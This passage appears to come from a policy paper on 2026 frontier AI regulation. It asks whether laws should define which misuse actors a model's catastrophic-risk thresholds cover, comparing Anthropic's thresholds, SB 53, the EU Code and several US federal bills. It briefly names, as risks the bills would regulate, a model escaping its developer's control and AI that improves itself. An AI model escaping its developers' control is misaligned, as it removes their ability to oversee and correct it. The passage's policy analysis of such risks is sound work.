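Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much the choice of actor can matter. SB 53 was in force by then, and the voluntary policy still had its older thresholds. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out the model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes a slightly weaker statement from the system card, that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The word "soon" suggests that Anthropic thought it could still rule out that threshold, but only barely.

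Zhang also reports that specialists who questioned the model regarded it as a force multiplier for research, meaning it makes skilled people more productive, but thought it incapable of truly novel insights. The table shows how that finding would probably be interpreted under each set of rules. It covers only help to people who are already skilled, and the judgements in the last column are not Anthropic's.

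| Rule | Whom it concerns | Probable reading of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy in force at the time (version 2.2) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Close to the threshold, because greatly speeding up existing work is enough |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Probably below the threshold, because the model lacks the specialist's originality |
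| OpenAI's tiers | Experts developing new threats | Probably Tier 1 |
| SB 53 | Nobody in particular | Probably expert-level assistance, but a catastrophic risk only if the risk is foreseeable and material |
| The EU Code | "Malicious actors" | Relevant, because the model could increase the impact of an attack |

The first two rows give Anthropic's view of the same kind of danger, five months apart. Under version 2.2, faster research could greatly help a state programme that already had a weapon in development, and the model's lack of new ideas would matter less. Under version 3.4, new ideas are much of what a world-leading specialist contributes. A model that looked close to the threshold in February could therefore look well below it in July without any change to the model or the evidence. This is a good reason to treat the revision as material, but it does not show that Anthropic made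 the revision to get that result. The current wording may well better describe what a capable team would still need to make a pandemic weapon.

Under SB 53, the model's answers could count as expert-level whether the user was a state scientist or a student, but Anthropic had to assess the model only against the company's own thresholds. Anthropic admitted that it might soon be unable to rule out the upper threshold, which helped it avoid the misleading statements about risk that the act forbids. A developer whose framework covered only novices could have released a similar model without mentioning state programmes.

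The Code would require more, because it calls for a margin for error and requires developers to define a tier the model has not reached. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below its top biological tier, it would need to add a higher one and decide which actors ranked above a state programme with expert teams. METR similarly noted in its sample framework that a company whose models had already reached the tier for non-experts needed a second tier, and suggested one for experts whom a model could raise to the level of a leading state programme. The AI Office could question Anthropic's choice, but in February 2026 it was still six months from having enforcement powers.

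## Whether the law should define the actor: supervision, bills and arguments in 2026

Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, which it exercises through the AI Office. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, and Anthropic has published its own proposals. The July text of one of the bills and Anthropic's proposals both let the developer decide who might misuse a model, but they would give people outside the company more chance to question that decision than SB 53 does.

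### What the AI Office can do about a developer's choice

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets the Commission demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The articles that grant these powers do not mention the people who might misuse a model.

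The power to test is probably the most useful one here. If a developer had studied only specialists, the AI Office could hire a contractor to recruit biology graduates and measure the uplift directly, without first having to show that the developer's choice was unreasonable. If the results raised a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. For that model, it would have replaced the developer's choice of actor with its own without writing a general definition.

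A fine for choosing the wrong actor would be harder to justify, because the company could reply that it had followed the Code. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act uses the term "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore seems to go too far in describing such a presumption as the main attraction of signing, meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Still, the AI Office would need a better reason for a fine than a preference for different participants.

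This legal difference makes a harmonised standard the strongest place in EU law to define a misuse actor, short of amending the Act. Companies that tested for the actor in the standard would get the formal presumption, and others would have to show that their own choice of actor was adequate. Guidance would be quicker to write but would affect companies differently. The Code commits its signatories to interpret the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance. CSET noted that Meta had already announced it would not sign. For Meta, the guidance would only be the regulator's view of what the Act requires.

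### The FRONTIER Act's weapons clause

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

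The FRONTIER Act began as a joint project of Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July text (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but in the clause on weapons it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". The developer would have to judge whether people could get the help elsewhere, rather than whether it was as good as an expert's. The new wording provides part of a baseline, but the clause still does not specify who receives the help.

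Under this wording, a simple tip that nobody had published could count, even if no expert would find it impressive. It is less clear whether help counts if a rival model also gives it. A developer could argue that anything a free chatbot provides is "publicly available". Elsewhere the bill excludes public information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, which suggests that the sponsors did not want rival models to count as public sources. But the weapons clause does not repeat that condition. If a court accepted the developer's argument, each free model a company released would reduce the help that counted for every other developer.

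The July text also adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. This probably covers the novice hackers whom SB 53 leaves out, because someone who gets malicious code from a model and then directs the attack has received help with a cyber weapon. The bill does not define the term, so a developer could dispute whether a short script that exploits one software flaw is a weapon. Even so, the clause would cover many more human attackers than SB 53 does.

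The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, would have widened the range of attackers covered in another way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a series of smaller attacks could count. The FRONTIER Act's July text keeps the single-incident condition.

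### Who would set thresholds under the federal bills

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, as under SB 53, the developer identifies the thresholds it uses. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements addressing each subject that a safety framework covers, including thresholds, and would review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could try to require every framework to have a threshold for, say, people with a bachelor's degree in biology. A company might object that the bill leaves thresholds to developers, but the duty to set minimum requirements would give the Under Secretary a stronger argument than New York's office has.

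Like SB 53, the July House of Representatives text would require a developer to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. SB 53 has no test for what is material, but the House text would have the Under Secretary write one. The Under Secretary could then specify that replacing "novice" with "expert" always counts as a material change.

Licensed independent verification organisations would assess whether safeguards are adequate at the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Each organisation would propose its own methods in its licence application, so two could assume different actors when estimating these probabilities. If developers could choose their verifier,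 they might choose the one with the more convenient assumption. The Under Secretary could prevent this by licensing only verifiers that test for the same minimum set of actors.

Trahan released a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it sets a federal floor for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would probably keep most of their freedom to choose which potential misusers their frameworks describe.

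Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that can refuse approval has more influence over which actor a company considers than one that can only seek a penalty afterwards. It could tell a company to test novices as well as specialists and submit the results. Over time, these decisions might produce a common description of the actor, though companies would learn it case by case.

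The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in taking the decision away from companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before use. A standard on biological weapons would be hard to write without deciding whose abilities matter, and the evaluators would have to decide that anyway when they designed a test with human participants. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers would keep the choice until about July 2028.

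| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests or verifies | Where someone would probably choose the misuse actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | The developer's framework and the verifier's methods |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through approvals | Independent verification organisations | Decisions on individual models |
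| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators | The federal standard or the evaluators' tests |
| Anthropic's June proposals | The developer, with possible agency guidance | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer's risk reports |

The government already has some influence without a new law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's voluntary reviews of new models amount to licensing in practice, although the President's executive order of 2 June states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors may find it hard to judge a company's tests if the company has barely described the attacker.

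### Anthropic's proposals to governments

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which advises governments, mainly the U.S. federal government. The framework recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's and does not name a misuse actor, though it mentions "sophisticated state actors" when discussing theft. Developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, but the proposals leave out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

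The most relevant proposal would have developers publish risk reports at least every six months. Each report would have to include "the threat models being tracked" and explain how the model's capabilities relate to them. A threat model describes how harm could come about and usually who would cause it. Anthropic does not explicitly require developers to identify who would cause the harm, so a developer might write only that its model could help people make a pathogen. But readers are also supposed to be able to judge the level of risk much as they would if they had all of the company's information. They could hardly do so if the developer reported a gain of 20 percentage points without saying whether it was for graduates or specialists.

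An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. The evaluator could therefore write that the company had studied the wrong people. Anthropic also warns against "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

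The government's own power to object might be narrower. One of the safeguards against overreach that Anthropic offers would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act if a report was missing, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. If the agency thought the company should have tested biology graduates, it could do nothing until an evaluator agreed. Another safeguard would strengthen the case for defining one actor for all companies, because it would require the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. That is difficult if one company measured help to novices and another measured help to experts.

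In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to the summary of Politico's account in The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill covers the risks of a model developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. This list describes what the model does without specifying who uses it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic agreed to revise it after similar criticism from safety advocates, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The critics' main concern was the power to block releases.

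### Arguments for a definition in law

Much of the public argument in 2026 is about who should set safety rules in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that "the government, not AI companies" should set binding standards. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither statement mentions misuse actors. A government could set a strict standard without describing them, for example by banning any model that scores above a certain level on a virology test, so the case for government standards doesn't by itself show that the law should define the actor.

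One reason for the law to define the actor, which follows from Zhang's point about baselines, is that results would become comparable. A statutory description would have changed the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds of spring 2025, which described different people and used different baseline years. Comparison requires a common actor, but two companies can still test the same sort of person on different tasks. If one asks graduates to write a plan in two days and another asks them to grow a harmless virus over several weeks, the results cannot be compared directly.

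A definition in law would also stop companies from moving their thresholds when a result is inconvenient. The Code already gives some protection by requiring companies to define their risk tiers in advance. CSET considers this requirement critical because it prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But a company can still amend its framework between releases. A statutory definition of the actor would not have prevented Anthropic from revising its biological threshold in May 2026, because the revision changed only a voluntary policy. It would, however, have prevented Anthropic from relying on the new wording alone in its compliance framework.

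The argument about enforcement seems stronger. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. An auditor can check whether participants had biology degrees or received the promised budget, but it is much harder to check whether a company "considered malicious actors". Neely, an adviser on AI governance, argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that definitions are often the most consequential part of a statute. He adds that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet.

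If the law described the actor in detail, companies could also no longer reduce their legal risk under SB 53 by being vague, and competitors would all face the same risk. The effect would be largest for xAI, whose December 2025 framework names no actor. Such a law would have required xAI to add at least one, and probably to run a different kind of test.

### Arguments against a definition in law

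Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, objects to fixed rules because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". In his statement on the website Capitol Releases, he argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and supports a competitive market of independent verifiers. He was discussing AI rules in general, but his objection applies well to a fixed legal definition of the actor. Anthropic rewrote the upper tier of its voluntary policy twice in 2026, and a legislature could hardly have revised a law that quickly.

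The baseline, meaning the tools the actor is assumed to have already, is the part of the definition most likely to go out of date. Suppose a law defined the actor as a biology graduate with the tools of 2023, who has a 5% chance of success. If free tools raised that chance to 30% by 2029 and a new model raised it to 32%, the model would add 27 percentage points over the 2023 tools but only 2 over the free tools of 2029. The law would still require strong safeguards for that model, and for every later model like it, even though they would add little to what free tools already provide.

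Other features of an actor change more slowly. A biology degree will probably mean much the same in 2029, and a regulator can adjust a budget for inflation or cheaper laboratory equipment. A statute could therefore set the actor's skill and group size and let an agency update the baseline and the budget. The House of Representatives text similarly sets computing and revenue thresholds in the statute, lets the Under Secretary raise them by regulation, and requires a review at least every two years. Freedman's alternative would still need a common description of the attacker, because competing verifiers could otherwise each assume a different one.

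Another objection is that detail might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's proposals allow redactions where disclosure would materially compromise public safety. Describing a person usually reveals little about how to make a weapon, but it can sometimes help an attacker. If a regulator announced that, after new tests, it had lowered the budget in its definition from $100,000 to $20,000, an attacker could infer that $20,000 might be enough. The regulator could reduce this risk by using broad budget classes and not explaining each change in public. The objection may justify keeping some evidence secret, but it is a weak reason to avoid naming an actor at all.

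The most serious objection to defining the actor in law is that companies would neglect everyone the law did not name. If the statute described only a biology graduate, for example, they would neglect trained virologists. One reply is to name several actors and make the list a minimum, as the Code does for thieves.

A longer list has a cost, because each actor needs a separate trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 10 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

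7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

people in each of its two groups, where *p* is the success rate without the model and *q* the rate with it. For graduates who go from 5% to 15%, this is about 140 people per group. For specialists who go from 60% to 70%, it is about 350, and specialists are harder to find and more expensive to hire. Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 had groups of 8 to 10. A law that required full trials for novices, experts and state teams would ask for far more than developers have done so far, and some companies would have to rely on written tests or expert opinion for the upper tiers. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a few actors carefully and accept weaker evidence for some of them.

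### Three middle courses

The mildest option is to require developers to describe the actor they have in mind but leave the choice of actor to them. A rule could require an entry for each of the five features, which would have changed nearly every framework published so far. xAI would have had to specify an actor, Google DeepMind would have had to say how much money "low to medium resourced" means, and Anthropic would have had to describe a cyber attacker. New York's office could probably introduce such a rule from 2027. But a developer could comply by describing a convenient actor, for example by writing that it had considered only state programmes, and the rule would give nobody the power to object.

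Defining a minimum actor in guidance or regulations would deal with that problem. The AI Office could recommend that every developer test for a biology graduate with a year and $50,000, and for a small team with recent PhDs, against a baseline that the office updates. The U.S. Under Secretary could attempt the same under the FRONTIER Act's July text. Whether this would have changed OpenAI's framework depends on the task that the guidance set for each actor. OpenAI's tiers do not clearly cover large gains for experts who make known weapons. Guidance that named an expert team would close that gap only if it covered known weapons as well as new ones.

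A third possibility is for an authority to keep confidential, detailed profiles of attackers, based partly on intelligence, which developers or their evaluators would test against in private. Anthropic proposes some of the mechanisms for this, including two-way channels for sharing intelligence on CBRN threats and a government function that would track which actors misuse models for cyberattacks. Evidence about who tries to build weapons would be a better basis for choosing an actor than each company's guess. However, the published frameworks might not change, and outsiders could not tell whether the authority had chosen well. Secrecy would also make it easier for the authority to drop an inconvenient actor under pressure from a company or a minister.

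A public minimum with a confidential supplement seems the best combination, because researchers could criticise the minimum while the authority kept sensitive details private. The findings on Claude Opus 4.6 could look much less worrying under Anthropic's voluntary policy of July 2026 than under the one in force that February. But if a regulator's minimum had required every compliance framework to include a state programme with its own experts, Anthropic would have had to keep assessing the model against that programme in July, whatever its voluntary policy said.
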